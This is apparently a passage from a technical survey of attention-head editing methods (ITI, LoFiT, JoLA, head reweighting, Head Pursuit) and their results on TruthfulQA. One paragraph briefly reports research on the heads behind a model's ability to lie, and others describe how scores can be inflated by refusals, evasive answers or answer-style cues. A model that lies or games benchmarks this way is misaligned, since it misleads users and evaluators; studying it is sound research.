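The family words don't show that training improved the model's reasoning about families. The prompt for CLUTRR ends with an unfinished sentence like "Anna is Tom's", and every correct answer is a kinship term. An offset that makes all kinship terms more likely would help the model answer in the right form. But the offset is the same for every story, so it can't contain the answer to any particular one. If training also improved the model's reasoning, the offsets must have done so by changing how later layers process the story,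 which can't be seen from a list of words.

The logit lens also skips all the layers between the edited head and the output. This matters little for the offsets in layers 30 and 31, which act almost directly on the next-token scores. It matters much more for the offset in layer 12, which most of the network can still transform and whose token list is also one of the noisiest.

Even a random vector has ten top tokens, and Yin and colleagues show only seven offsets, saying that "some" are interpretable. Decoding every offset, and random vectors of the same length for comparison, would give a fairer picture. The lists are decent evidence that training pushed a few late heads toward the task's vocabulary, but they provide little evidence about how LoFiT improves accuracy.

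### JoLA: choosing and editing in one run

Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025) object in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* that LoFiT chooses heads using one kind of edit in its first run and then trains another kind in its second. They also object that the user must set $K$ by hand and that the second run can't replace a poor head with a better one.

JoLA trains a scaling vector and an offset vector at every head and gives each vector its own gate, a number between 0 and 1. For a single head, the edit is

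$$z \leftarrow (1 + g_s A)\odot z + g_o\, v$$

where $g_s$ is the gate for the scales and $g_o$ the gate for the offset. With both gates at 0, the head works as it did in the original model. With one gate open, JoLA only scales the head or only shifts it, and with both open, it does both.

The difficulty is getting most gates to close completely. A plain on-off switch has no useful gradient, so gradient descent can't train it. Lai and colleagues borrow a solution from research on pruning neural networks, the Hard-Concrete distribution, which Louizos and colleagues introduced in 2018. Each gate has one trained number $\phi$. At every training step, the software draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

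$$s = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \phi}{\tau}\right), \qquad g = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\bigr)$$

The second formula stretches $s$ to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips it, so the gate is often exactly 0 or 1 but can also take values in between, where gradients can pass through. The stretching limits come from Louizos and colleagues, and JoLA sets the temperature $\tau$ to 0.33. With these values, a gate is at least partly open 69% of the time when $\phi = 0$ and 10% of the time when $\phi = -3$.

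This probability has a simple formula, so training can penalize it directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{l,i} \Bigl[P\bigl(g_s^{(l,i)} \neq 0\bigr) + P\bigl(g_o^{(l,i)} \neq 0\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates, so Lai and colleagues call it an expected-L0 penalty (the L0 "norm" of a list counts its nonzero entries). LoFiT's L1 penalty instead grows with the size of an edit, so it shrinks useful edits along with useless ones. This is acceptable in LoFiT because it discards the scales. JoLA keeps its edits, and its penalty depends on whether a gate is open, regardless of the size of the vector behind it.

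After training, JoLA replaces each random gate with its expected value and drops the edits whose expected gate is close to zero. The gates are then constants, so the whole edit can be stored in the model's weights. The scales multiply the rows of the head's output block, and the offset becomes a bias.

JoLA therefore has no $K$, but someone still has to choose $\lambda$, which sets how strongly training favors a small edit. A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. JoLA is more flexible, though, because the number of edited heads can differ between tasks and a head can drop out at any point in training.

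Lai and colleagues ran many of their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which, like Llama 2-7B, has 1,024 heads that each output 128 numbers. JoLA trains two vectors and two gate parameters for each head, or 264,192 numbers, about 0.0033% of the model. Lai and colleagues list its share as 0.0002%, or about 16,000 numbers, which presumably includes only the edits that remain active. They give LoFiT's share as 0.002% in one place and 0.0002% in another. Both figures are plausible if the first includes LoFiT's two runs and the second includes only the final offsets at 128 heads.

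### Do the gates help?

Lai and colleagues tested the gates on six tasks, covering commonsense questions, law, physics and turning structured data into text, with 200 training examples per task. JoLA did better with the gates than without them. The researchers suggest that some heads are safe to edit while editing others disrupts the model, and that the gates learn to leave those other heads unedited.

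This ablation shows that restricting the edits helps, but not that the gates select the right heads. Removing the gates means training all 262,144 scales and offsets on 200 examples, which risks overfitting regardless of which heads are useful. Closing the same number of gates at random would test whether the choice of heads matters. A comparison with three methods from head-pruning research is more informative, because those methods also select a subset of heads. JoLA outperformed all three, especially when data was scarce.

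A second ablation gave each head one gate for both of its vectors. This improved on the unedited model but did worse than separate gates, so it seems useful to let some heads have only an offset or only scales.

Lai and colleagues also tracked the gates while training on OBQA, a set of science questions. All the gates started open, and more closed as training went on. They interpret this as redundant heads dropping out, but the penalty pushes every gate toward zero, so gates would tend to close anyway. A better test would be whether the same heads stay open when training uses different examples.

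Lai and colleagues used one random seed to sample the training data, so every run on a task used the same 200 examples. In *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of examples can have a very large effect on accuracy in a similar setting with 10 to 100 examples, so they averaged over ten different samples. Small differences between versions of JoLA could therefore depend on which examples were sampled.

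Later work uses gates like JoLA's for other purposes. *Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing for Safer Localized LLM Adaptation* also learns sparse, gated scales and offsets, but first estimates which directions in the model's activations are involved in refusing harmful requests, then keeps all the edits perpendicular to them. On two question-answering datasets, accuracy stayed competitive, and the model was easier to protect against harmful requests than after unconstrained editing. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) train soft gates over heads to find out what the heads do, not to adapt the model.

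A method can also learn which heads to edit without learning the vectors. *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* (2026) uses gradients to find the relevant heads and then injects vectors derived from examples in a prompt. Yin and colleagues did the opposite in one experiment, keeping ITI's choice of heads and training the vectors.

### Offsets against scales

Before designing JoLA, Lai and colleagues tested the two kinds of edit separately and found that offsets consistently improved performance more than scales did. They argue that an offset adjusts the head's output directly while preserving the original features, whereas scaling changes the activations uniformly and may distort them. This isn't entirely convincing, since their scaling vectors have a separate factor for each entry and so don't have to change the output uniformly.

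Part of the difference could come from the optimizer. Lai and colleagues train with AdamW, which changes each number by roughly the learning rate at every step, almost regardless of the size of its gradient. Changing an offset by that amount changes the head's output by the same amount, while changing a scale by that amount changes the output by the learning rate times the current output. If most outputs are smaller than 1, training offsets therefore changes them faster. Tuning a separate learning rate for each kind of edit would show how much this matters.

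Other evidence suggests that scaling is enough for some tasks. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, trained single multipliers that strengthen, weaken or reverse directions already present in a model's activations. On synthetic tasks, these worked about as well as steering vectors while changing far fewer numbers. This is compatible with Lai and colleagues' finding if the synthetic tasks mostly required the model to rely more on information it already had, while Lai and colleagues' tasks also required something new, such as a particular answer format.

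JoLA keeps both kinds of edit. Lai and colleagues describe it as prioritizing offsets, but the penalty is the same for both gates, so any preference has to come from training.

### One number per head

Attention head reweighting (AHR) is the simplest of the three designs. Oikarinen and colleagues give each head a single trained number $b_l^i$, which starts at zero and multiplies the head's whole contribution to the residual stream:

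$$h_t^{l+1} = h_t^l + \sum_{i=1}^{H} (1 + b_l^i)\, z_t^{(l,i)}\, W_O^{(l,i)} + m_t^l$$

This is equivalent to LoFiT's first run alone, with all 128 entries of the scaling vector forced to be equal. Llama 2-7B would need 1,024 trained numbers. The four models that Oikarinen and colleagues used need between 512 and 1,200, while the smallest version of LoRA trains between 106,496 and 479,232. After training, multiplying each head's output block by $1 + b_l^i$ builds the edit into the weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

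A small example with invented figures shows the difference between one number, a scaling vector and an offset. Suppose a head outputs $(3, 4)$ on one text and $(0.3, -0.4)$ on another.

| Edit | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (0.3, −0.4) |
| One number, 0.5 | (4.5, 6) | (0.45, −0.6) |
| Scaling vector, (−1, 0.5) | (0, 6) | (0, −0.6) |
| Offset, (−3, 2) | (0, 6) | (−2.7, 1.6) |

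A single number can strengthen a head's contribution, weaken it, remove it (at −1) or reverse it (below −1), but it can't change the mix of information within it. If a head carries both a useful signal and a harmful one, AHR amplifies or suppresses both. A scaling vector can scale them separately if they lie in different entries. An offset can add something the head never produced, but it adds the same thing for every text. In the table, the scaling vector and the offset have the same effect on the first text and very different effects on the second.

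It is uncertain whether signals lie in separate entries. Lai and colleagues note that activation editing relies on the intuition that models encode many meaningful properties along individual coordinates. However, rotating a head's 128 output coordinates and reversing the rotation in its output block leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The rotation changes which edits a scaling vector can make, but not which edits one number per head or an offset can make. The extra freedom of a scaling vector is therefore useful only if training happened to arrange the coordinates conveniently.

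AHR's loss combines cross-entropy on the correct labels with a penalty on the size of the changes:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P(y_i \mid X_i) + \lambda \Bigl(\sum_{l,i} |b_l^i|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

The exponent $p$ is 1 or 2. The choice makes very little difference to accuracy, but $p = 1$ concentrates the changes in fewer heads. The prompt $X_i$ contains the first $i - 1$ examples with their answers, followed by the $i$-th question. Oikarinen and colleagues put ten examples in each prompt and train on all ten answers at once, which they call in-context fine-tuning.

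This procedure accounts for much of AHR's success with small datasets. It raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points for AHR, LoRA and the other methods. Without it, none of them beat a model that hadn't been fine-tuned but had the same examples in its prompt. AHR's advantage over the best alternative was smaller, about 4 points with ten training examples, averaged over six text-classification datasets. With 100 examples, LoRA was slightly ahead.

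With so few numbers, researchers can test individual heads by hand. In Llama-3.2-1B, two heads in layer 15 received large positive weights on all four datasets that Oikarinen and colleagues examined. Setting just these two weights to −1, which switches the heads off, lowered average accuracy from 70.7% to 66.8%. Setting them to +1, which doubles the heads' contributions, had a smaller effect, raising accuracy to 71.7%.

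A single weight is still hard to interpret. One head in layer 14 received a large positive weight only on a task that asks whether a web address is legitimate or a phishing attempt. At the last token of the prompt, this head attends only to the word "Phishing", whatever the correct answer is. Oikarinen and colleagues believe that it specializes in detecting phishing. A simpler possibility is that it mostly copies the label, which makes the answer "Phishing" more likely. In that case, amplifying the head would help a model that gives this answer too rarely, but it wouldn't make the model better at recognizing suspicious addresses.

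*Focusing on Language* similarly learns a soft weighting over the heads that handle particular languages in multilingual models. Both approaches depend on the model already having heads useful for the task. Oikarinen and colleagues found AHR better suited to tasks with simple outputs, such as classification, than to tasks that need fine control over the text. Other fine-tuning methods outperformed it with about 300 examples or more.

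## How much more truthful do head edits make a model?

On TruthfulQA, ITI raises LLaMA-7B's True × Info score from about 30% to about 43%. LoFiT raises the score of a similar model, Llama 2-7B, from 33% to 59%, which is about as high as fine-tuning methods that change many more parameters. However, models can also gain points on this benchmark by refusing to answer or by imitating the style of its true answers.

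### ITI against prompting and fine-tuning

Li and colleagues first gave every method only 5% of the questions, about 40, because few-shot prompting can fit only a limited number of worked examples in the prompt. Their supervised baseline trained all of LLaMA-7B's weights on true and false answers, alternating with ordinary web text to limit damage to the model's other behavior. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs. The informative share is True × Info divided by True.

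| LLaMA-7B | True | Informative | True × Info | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31.6 | 96.5 | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.1 | 76.6 | 36.1 | 24.2 |
| ITI | 49.1 | 88.6 | 43.5 | 25.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 100 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Few-shot prompting and ITI | 53.5 | 96.1 | 51.4 | 32.5 |

ITI and fine-tuning produced almost the same share of true answers. ITI scored higher mainly because the fine-tuned model gave twice as many uninformative answers. Few-shot prompting beat both. Adding ITI to it gained another 1.9 points, which is small next to the variation of several points between ITI runs. If there is room in the prompt, examples therefore help more than ITI does. (The prompt may have had an unfair advantage, since Li and colleagues say in one place that it used 5% of the questions and in another that it used 10%.)

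The ITI paper also lists published scores for unedited LLaMA models: 29% for the 7B model, 41% for 13B, 48% for 33B and 53% for 65B. ITI raised the score on this benchmark about as much as moving from the 7B model to the 13B one.

The gains were larger on Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA-7B that other groups had fine-tuned to follow instructions. ITI raised Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1% and Vicuna from 51.5% to 74.0%. Li and colleagues don't explain why these models gained more. They used half of the questions at a time in these tests, as in their usual two-fold cross-validation, but the extra data probably isn't the reason, because LLaMA-7B itself reached only 42.3% with half of the questions.

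These scores are less stable than reporting them to one decimal place implies. Li and colleagues print LLaMA-7B's answers from one cross-validated run, in which 54.5% were true, but their results table gives 45.1% for the same kind of experiment.

### Refusals and evasive answers

The prompt in these experiments tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. Li and colleagues found that stronger edits produced more of these replies, all of which count as truthful. True × Info is meant to correct for this but only partly does.

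Suppose a share $t$ of a model's answers are both truthful and informative, and all the others are false but informative. If the model replaces a share $r$ of its answers, all of them false, with refusals, its score becomes

$$(t + r)(1 - r) = t + r\,(1 - t - r)$$

which is higher than $t$ as long as some false answers remain. A model that starts at 30% and refuses half of the questions it would have got wrong scores 42%, without answering a single extra question correctly. That is about the score LLaMA-7B reached with ITI.

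But ITI didn't become more truthful by refusing that often. If it had, only 65% of its answers would have been informative, and 88.6% were. When ITI uses 5% of the questions, 49.1% of its answers are truthful, so at least 49.1 + 88.6 − 100 = 37.7% are both truthful and informative. The share is exactly 37.7% if every uninformative answer is truthful, as refusals are.

| Model | True × Info, before and after ITI | Minimum share both truthful and informative, before and after |
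|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (5% of questions) | 30.5 → 43.5 | 28.1 → 37.7 |
| Alpaca (two-fold) | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.1 → 64.3 |
| Vicuna (two-fold) | 51.5 → 74.0 | 48.2 → 72.1 |

On this stricter measure, LLaMA-7B's gain shrinks from 13 points to about 10, while Alpaca's and Vicuna's hardly change. Refusals therefore explain only a small part of ITI's improvement.

Evasive answers are harder to rule out. The printed answers cover 22 questions about superstitions. ITI turned eight false answers into true ones and no true answers into false ones, and most of the eight are real corrections rather than evasions. For example, the edited model's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror is that the pieces will break.

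On 23 questions that describe a little-known person and ask for the name, ITI again turned eight answers from false to true, but here none of the eight names the right person. When the correct answer was Steve Jurvetson, the unedited model's answer was "Steve Jobs". With ITI, the answer was that Steve Jobs co-founded Apple and was the CEO of NeXT, which is true but describes the wrong man. For Jennifer Love Hewitt, the answer changed from "Jennifer Lopez" to "Jennifer". Two of the others are refusals or statements that the answer is unknown.

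### How LoFiT compares with ITI

Yin and colleagues compared LoFiT with ITI on three newer base models, editing 3% of the heads in each. They also tested representation engineering (RepE), which adds a computed direction to a whole layer instead of to selected heads. The table gives MC1 and MC2 in percent, averaged over two random seeds.

| Model | No edit | ITI | RepE | LoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
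| Gemma-7B | 31.5 / 48.1 | 29.7 / 50.0 | 38.5 / 53.7 | 60.5 / 79.4 |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4 / 43.4 | 33.4 / 49.5 | 46.8 / 64.4 | 58.1 / 75.8 |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1 / 44.3 | 32.7 / 47.7 | 43.7 / 66.4 | 56.7 / 76.0 |

LoFiT scores far higher than ITI, but this comparison doesn't separate the effects of two differences between the methods. LoFiT selects different heads, and it trains its offsets on pairs of true and false answers, while ITI only averages activations. LoFiT's training targets nearly the same thing that MC1 and MC2 measure.

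Almost all of LoFiT's advantage over ITI comes from training the offsets. When Yin and colleagues trained offsets at the heads ITI selects, Llama 2-7B scored 57.1% on MC1. Training therefore accounts for 23.7 of the 24.7 points between the two methods, and the choice of heads accounts for the other point. The table shows that a few thousand trained numbers can raise the score much more than computed ones, but it isn't evidence that LoFiT found better places to edit.

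Generated answers are a fairer test because the training targets them less directly. For this test, Yin and colleagues apparently edited 10% of the heads, and they had GPT-4 judge the answers. They trained LoRA and RED on the same preference pairs.

| Method | Llama 2-7B: True | Info | True × Info | Llama 2-13B: True | Info | True × Info |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 35.7 | 92.7 | 33.1 | 38.6 | 93.9 | 36.3 |
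| ITI | 52.3 | 81.4 | 42.6 | 46.9 | 78.5 | 36.8 |
| LoRA | 64.3 | 88.0 | 56.6 | 67.2 | 90.5 | 60.8 |
| LoFiT | 67.2 | 87.5 | 58.9 | 67.5 | 90.7 | 61.2 |
| RED | 66.5 | 91.4 | 60.8 | 67.0 | 94.6 | 63.4 |

LoFiT's lead over ITI on Llama 2-7B drops to 16 points but is still large. The three trained methods score within about four points of each other, with RED slightly ahead on both models because its answers are more often informative. On Llama 2-13B, ITI gains only half a point over the unedited model. Its minimum share of answers that are both truthful and informative falls from 32.5% to 25.4%, so ITI may have made the model give fewer such answers.

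The sample answers suggest that training can sometimes correct a model's factual error. Asked who directed *Return of the Jedi*, Llama 2-7B said George Lucas, both unedited and with ITI. It correctly named Richard Marquand with LoFiT, but also with LoRA, so the improvement isn't specific to editing heads. Yin and colleagues show only six questions, too few to tell how often this happens.

### Multiple-choice scores and judges

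In the 5% experiment, ITI raised the share of true generated answers by 17.5 points but MC1 by only 0.2. Supervised fine-tuning also made generated answers more truthful, but it lowered MC1. Generated answers can become more truthful without MC1 rising because MC1 compares only the probabilities of fixed answers. For example, an edit that makes "I have no comment" more likely can change what the model writes without changing which listed answer ranks first.

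The best settings for multiple-choice scores can also be wrong for True × Info. *Steering When Necessary*, which steers heads in the chat version of Llama 2-7B, reports that MC1, MC2 and the share of true answers kept rising as the edit grew, but the share of informative answers fell. As a result, the best True × Info score came at a different setting from the best MC2 score. A paper that reports only multiple-choice results can therefore recommend an edit that makes the model's own answers less useful.

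Scores for generated answers have a different weakness, because they depend on a judge that makes mistakes. Li and colleagues checked their fine-tuned GPT-3 judges against ratings from a person who didn't know which answers came from ITI. The judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but didn't seem biased toward either version of the model. Some of the printed verdicts are plainly wrong. Answers counted as true include claims that organ donation is dangerous because the donor may die and that Salieri wasn't a contemporary of Mozart.

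Yin and colleagues showed GPT-4 the benchmark's correct and incorrect reference answers when it judged truthfulness. There is evidence that references help. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek V3 grade answers to mathematics problems. Its agreement with the correct verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. But they stress that this works well only with recent models, and *LOFIT* used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023.

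The prompt for informativeness is less carefully written. It instructs GPT-4 to treat a refusal as uninformative if the question is "unanswerable, i.e. you know the answer", which is contradictory. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) uses another judge, GPT-5.1, to compare its method, TruthProbe, with ITI on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Can a model score well without knowing the facts?

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. The tree uses the fact that wrong options tend to paraphrase or imply one another. Turner's working version scored about 67%.

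The benchmark's creators responded with the two-option version described earlier. They compared models on both versions and concluded in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* that past results were probably valid, partly because nearly all the models scored higher with two options, so the extra options didn't seem to have helped. This is weak evidence, because guessing scores 50% with two options and only about 20% with five. The close correlation between the old and new scores is stronger evidence.

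ITI and LoFiT learn from TruthfulQA's answers, and the true answers share a style that these methods can pick up along with, or instead of, anything about truth. This is a bigger problem for them than clues a model could get from seeing the options together, since head-editing papers compute MC1 without showing the options that way.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features, such as an answer's length and the number of negations in it. Without seeing the questions, it identified the true answers in the revised version 68.9% of the time, and most of the signal came from negation. According to the project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. A stronger classifier, a four-billion-parameter language model that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned on the answer options alone, reached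 83% on the revised version.

Namjoo and colleagues also tested classifiers on 131 new questions that reverse the pattern, with hedges and negations in the false answers and bare assertions in the true ones. One language model generated the questions, a second screened them, and people then checked them by hand. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA was right on 26.7% of them, well below chance, evidently because it had learned the style of the answers. Training it on a cleaned subset of 476 TruthfulQA pairs raised its accuracy to 45.0%. ITI's probes were trained on the same benchmark and could have the same weakness.

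Steering along a direction that partly represents denial would still make a model more truthful on TruthfulQA, where many questions rest on a false premise and "nothing happens" is the right answer. Namjoo and colleagues caution that a negative answer is often appropriate for this reason. The same steering would make answers worse where the premise is true. Yin and colleagues asked Llama 2-7B why snakes stretch out near other animals, for which the reference answer is warmth. With ITI, the model replied that snakes don't do this. With RED it also gave a denial, and with LoRA it said that snakes have no ears. With LoFiT it mentioned warmth, but added that the behavior isn't common. Testing edited models on the 131 reversed questions would show how much of their improvement comes from a tendency toward denial.

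The split between training and test questions may also inflate these methods' scores. TruthfulQA includes a question about where it never stops raining and another about where it rains literally all the time, and both have the same reference answer. A random split will often put one in the training half and the other in the test half. This probably matters more for LoFiT, which trains on the answers themselves, than for ITI, which only averages over them.

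### Results on newer models

These experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, and ITI's results on later models are much more mixed. In the IDEEA experiments, ITI improved four of six models and made two worse, with a median gain of about 4 points, although the researchers tried only fairly weak edits. On Gemma 3 12B, it had no effect until Torop and colleagues reversed the direction at some heads.

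Other recent work supports the idea that a few heads affect truthfulness. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) tests lying, which is different from repeating a misconception. The researchers switched off heads one at a time in three layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at the last token only, and measured how much the model's ability to lie fell over 50 prompts. Only a few of the 84 heads had much effect.

*Steer2Edit* (2026) turns steering directions into edits of individual model components. For truthfulness, editing attention helped more than editing MLPs, and in several models most edits weakened components. ITI can't weaken a head this way, since it only adds a fixed vector to the output.

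TruthfulQA may soon be of little use for testing such edits on the strongest models. Its creators estimated in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to human performance on the two-option version, which leaves little room for an edit to improve the score.

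## How are the heads to edit chosen?

ITI keeps the heads with the most accurate probes, and LoFiT keeps those with the largest trained scales. Researchers also use many other scores. Some measure the information in a head's output, while others measure what the head adds to the model's answer, the effect of changing the head, or how much training would change it. A head can rank near the top on one score and near the bottom on another.

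### What the scores measure

In the table, $z$ is the head output, $W_O$ is the head's block of the output projection, and $m$ is any measure of how well the model does on a task. A run means passing one example through the model. The compute figures are for $n$ examples and a model with 1,024 heads.

| Score | Formula for one head | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | share of held-out examples that $\operatorname{sigmoid}(\theta\cdot z)$ classifies correctly | labelled examples | $n$ runs and 1,024 small classifiers |
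| Direct logit attribution | $(z W_O)\cdot(u_{\text{right}}-u_{\text{wrong}})$ | prompts with a right and a wrong next token | $n$ runs |
| Ablation | $m - m_{z\leftarrow 0}$ | any task with a score | about $1{,}024\,n$ runs |
| Activation patching | $m - m_{z\leftarrow z'}$ | matched pairs of prompts | about $1{,}024\,n$ runs |
| Gradient times activation | $z\cdot \partial m/\partial z$ | a measure $m$ with a gradient | $n$ runs, forward and backward |
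| Size of a learned edit | $\lVert A\rVert$ or $\lVert v\rVert$ | training examples | one training run |
| Gates | trained value of $g$ | training examples | one or two training runs |
| Concept fit | share of the output that a concept's words explain | prompts and a word list | $n$ runs and one fit per head |

Measuring probe accuracy takes little compute because a single run of the model per example gives the outputs of all the heads. However, probe accuracy often fails to distinguish between heads. In *Locus*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) plotted it for three models on three tasks and found high values across many heads and layers.

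Direct logit attribution measures how much a head pushes the model toward the right answer. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model computes it as the dot product of the final stream vector and that token's vector $u$ in the output matrix. Because the stream is a sum, each head contributes its own share of every logit, if we ignore how the final normalization depends on the other contributions. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen et al., 2026) measured these shares on a task that requires finding information in a long text. Within a given layer, a few heads contributed substantially and many others almost nothing. Direct logit attribution leaves out a head's effects through later layers.

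Ablation includes those indirect effects, because the later layers process the altered stream. It takes a lot of compute, since every head needs its own set of runs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes switching off each head in turn on 300 fact-checking examples and keeping the 100 heads whose removal most changed the model's uncertainty. With 1,024 heads, this would take about 307,000 runs. The score uses the absolute change, so it doesn't distinguish heads that make the model more certain from heads that make it less certain.

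Activation patching replaces the head's output with $z'$, its output on a different prompt. Tan and colleagues describe the usual setup, in which the second prompt differs from the first by a minimal edit that changes the right answer, such as "France" to "Italy" in a question about capitals. If the model's preference for the original answer drops sharply, the head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Path patching, a finer version, changes only what one head passes to one later head.

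Gradient times activation estimates the effect of ablation without performing it. Moving the output from $z$ to 0 changes $m$ by about $-z\cdot\partial m/\partial z$, if $m$ is roughly linear over that range. A backward pass gives this gradient for every head at once. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) compares this score with direct logit attribution on prompts with conflicting instructions. The two scores selected heads that worked about equally well, but direct logit attribution took much less compute. Steering only the heads that direct logit attribution had left out was sometimes worse than not steering, so the heads it selected did matter for this task.

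The remaining general-purpose scores come from training. LoFiT uses the size of a head's scales, and JoLA uses gates. Nam and colleagues train their gates twice, once with a penalty that pushes them toward 1 ($G^+$) and once with a penalty that pushes them toward 0 ($G^-$). A head is facilitating, meaning that it is needed for the task, if its gate stays open despite the penalty toward 0 (scored as $G^-$). It is interfering if its gate closes despite the penalty toward 1 ($1-G^+$), and irrelevant if its gate follows the penalty both times ($G^+(1-G^-)$). Unlike a probe's accuracy, these scores distinguish heads that help from heads that do harm. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same scheme to look for heads behind confident errors.

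### An example in which the scores disagree

In an invented example, a model must label statements "true" or "false" based on the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false". Two heads, A and B, each output two numbers. Only the second number affects this difference, and it is added directly to it. No later layer uses the first number.

| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Output of head A | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
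| Output of head B | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Logit difference, full model | 2 | −2 |
| Logit difference without A | 2 | −2 |
| Logit difference without B | −1 | −5 |

A probe on head A classifies every statement correctly, but switching the head off changes nothing. A probe on head B does no better than chance because that head's output is always the same. Yet head B corrects a bias in the rest of the model. Without it, the model labels every statement "false" and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

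Slightly different causal scores would also miss head B. Some researchers use mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average instead of zero. Head B's average output is (0, 3), so mean ablation would change nothing. Direct logit attribution toward the correct label gives head B +3 on true statements and −3 on false ones, which average to 0.

None of these scores directly measures how useful an edit would be. Shifting head A along its probe direction, (1, 0), has no effect on the answer. But adding (0, 1) to the output of either head raises the logit difference by 1, even though the heads currently do very different things. So a trained offset could work well at a head that ablation ranks last.

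Real heads show a similar mismatch between probe accuracy and causal effect. For each of several types of security flaw in code, the researchers in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) switched off the 256 heads with the best probes, one by one. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and causal effect was between −0.07 and 0.02. The head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy, so a method that edits only the top 48 heads would have missed it for every type. Because the test left out all heads below the top 256, it may understate how well probe accuracy separates useful heads from useless ones across the whole model.

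Choosing heads by probe accuracy can also make a model worse. *COMPASS* reports that steering the heads that best distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% for Qwen3-4B. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* likewise reports no consistent benefit from choosing heads this way. The method introduced in *COMPASS* instead selects heads by how much their contributions shift the next-token logits, and it consistently improved on ordinary prompting across three models. This result is more encouraging than the others on steering reasoning and suggests that a poor choice of heads may explain some of the failures.

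### Choosing heads by the words they write

To change how much a model talks about something, one can look for heads that push it toward the relevant words. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) start with a list of words for a concept, such as colors, and take each word's vector from the model's output matrix. They then measure how much of a head's contribution to the residual stream these vectors can reproduce.

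The procedure, simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit (SOMP), builds the approximation one word at a time:

1. Run the model on many prompts and average the head's contribution over the tokens of each one. Stack the averages as the rows of a matrix $H$.
2. Find the word vector that best matches what remains unexplained across all the prompts together.
3. Add this vector to the chosen set $D_S$ and refit the coefficients $W$ so that $W D_S$ is as close to $H$ as possible.
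4. Repeat, typically 50 times.

The head's score is the share of its output that the chosen words explain. Tallini and colleagues write it as

$$\text{EVR} = 1 - \frac{\lVert H - W D_S\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H\rVert_F^2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and EVR stands for explained-variance ratio. Applying the logit lens to one example amounts to a single step of this procedure.

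When run without a restricted word list, SOMP returns words that describe what a head tends to write. For one head in Mistral-7B, these were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English", and for another they were the names of five months.

Basile and colleagues edited the selected heads by multiplying each head's whole output by a constant. Multiplying by −1 reverses the head's contribution, and multiplying by 5 amplifies it. They tested both on photograph captions written by LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that takes images and text. The table shows the number of concept words left after reversal, as a percentage of the original number, and caption quality relative to the unedited model.

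| Concept | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | Caption quality, 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 27 | 18 | 14 | 80 |
| Sentiments | 10 | 10 | 3 | 97 |
| Quantity | 84 | 10 | 9 | 81 |

Amplifying 32 heads multiplied the number of color words by 2.4, sentiment words by 4.6 and quantity words by 1.6.

The paper's main claim is that editing as few as 1% of the heads can reliably suppress or enhance a concept. Editing 8 of this model's 1,024 heads (0.8%) was enough for colors and sentiments but not for quantity. In Mistral-7B, reversing 8 heads lowered the number of toxic responses by only 17% on two sets of prompts designed to provoke offensive text. Reversing 32 heads (about 3%) lowered it by 34% on one set and 51% on the other.

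The multi-step score, SOMP, finds more specific heads than the logit lens. When Basile and colleagues reversed heads chosen by the average logit of country names, Mistral-7B got worse at trivia questions in general. When they reversed heads chosen with SOMP, it got worse at questions with a country as the answer more than at other questions. In the caption test, the 8 heads chosen by the logit lens had no effect on the number of color words.

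This method finds heads that help produce certain words, which may not be the heads that work out which word is correct. Reversing 32 heads that write digit names cut LLaVA's accuracy on handwritten digits to 12% of its original value, but the model might still have recognized the digits and failed only to name them. The heads selected also depend on the word list. For Gemma 3, Basile and colleagues had to remove sentiment words that the model splits into several tokens, because those words led SOMP to select heads that write individual letters.

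### Turning the concept score into a steering method

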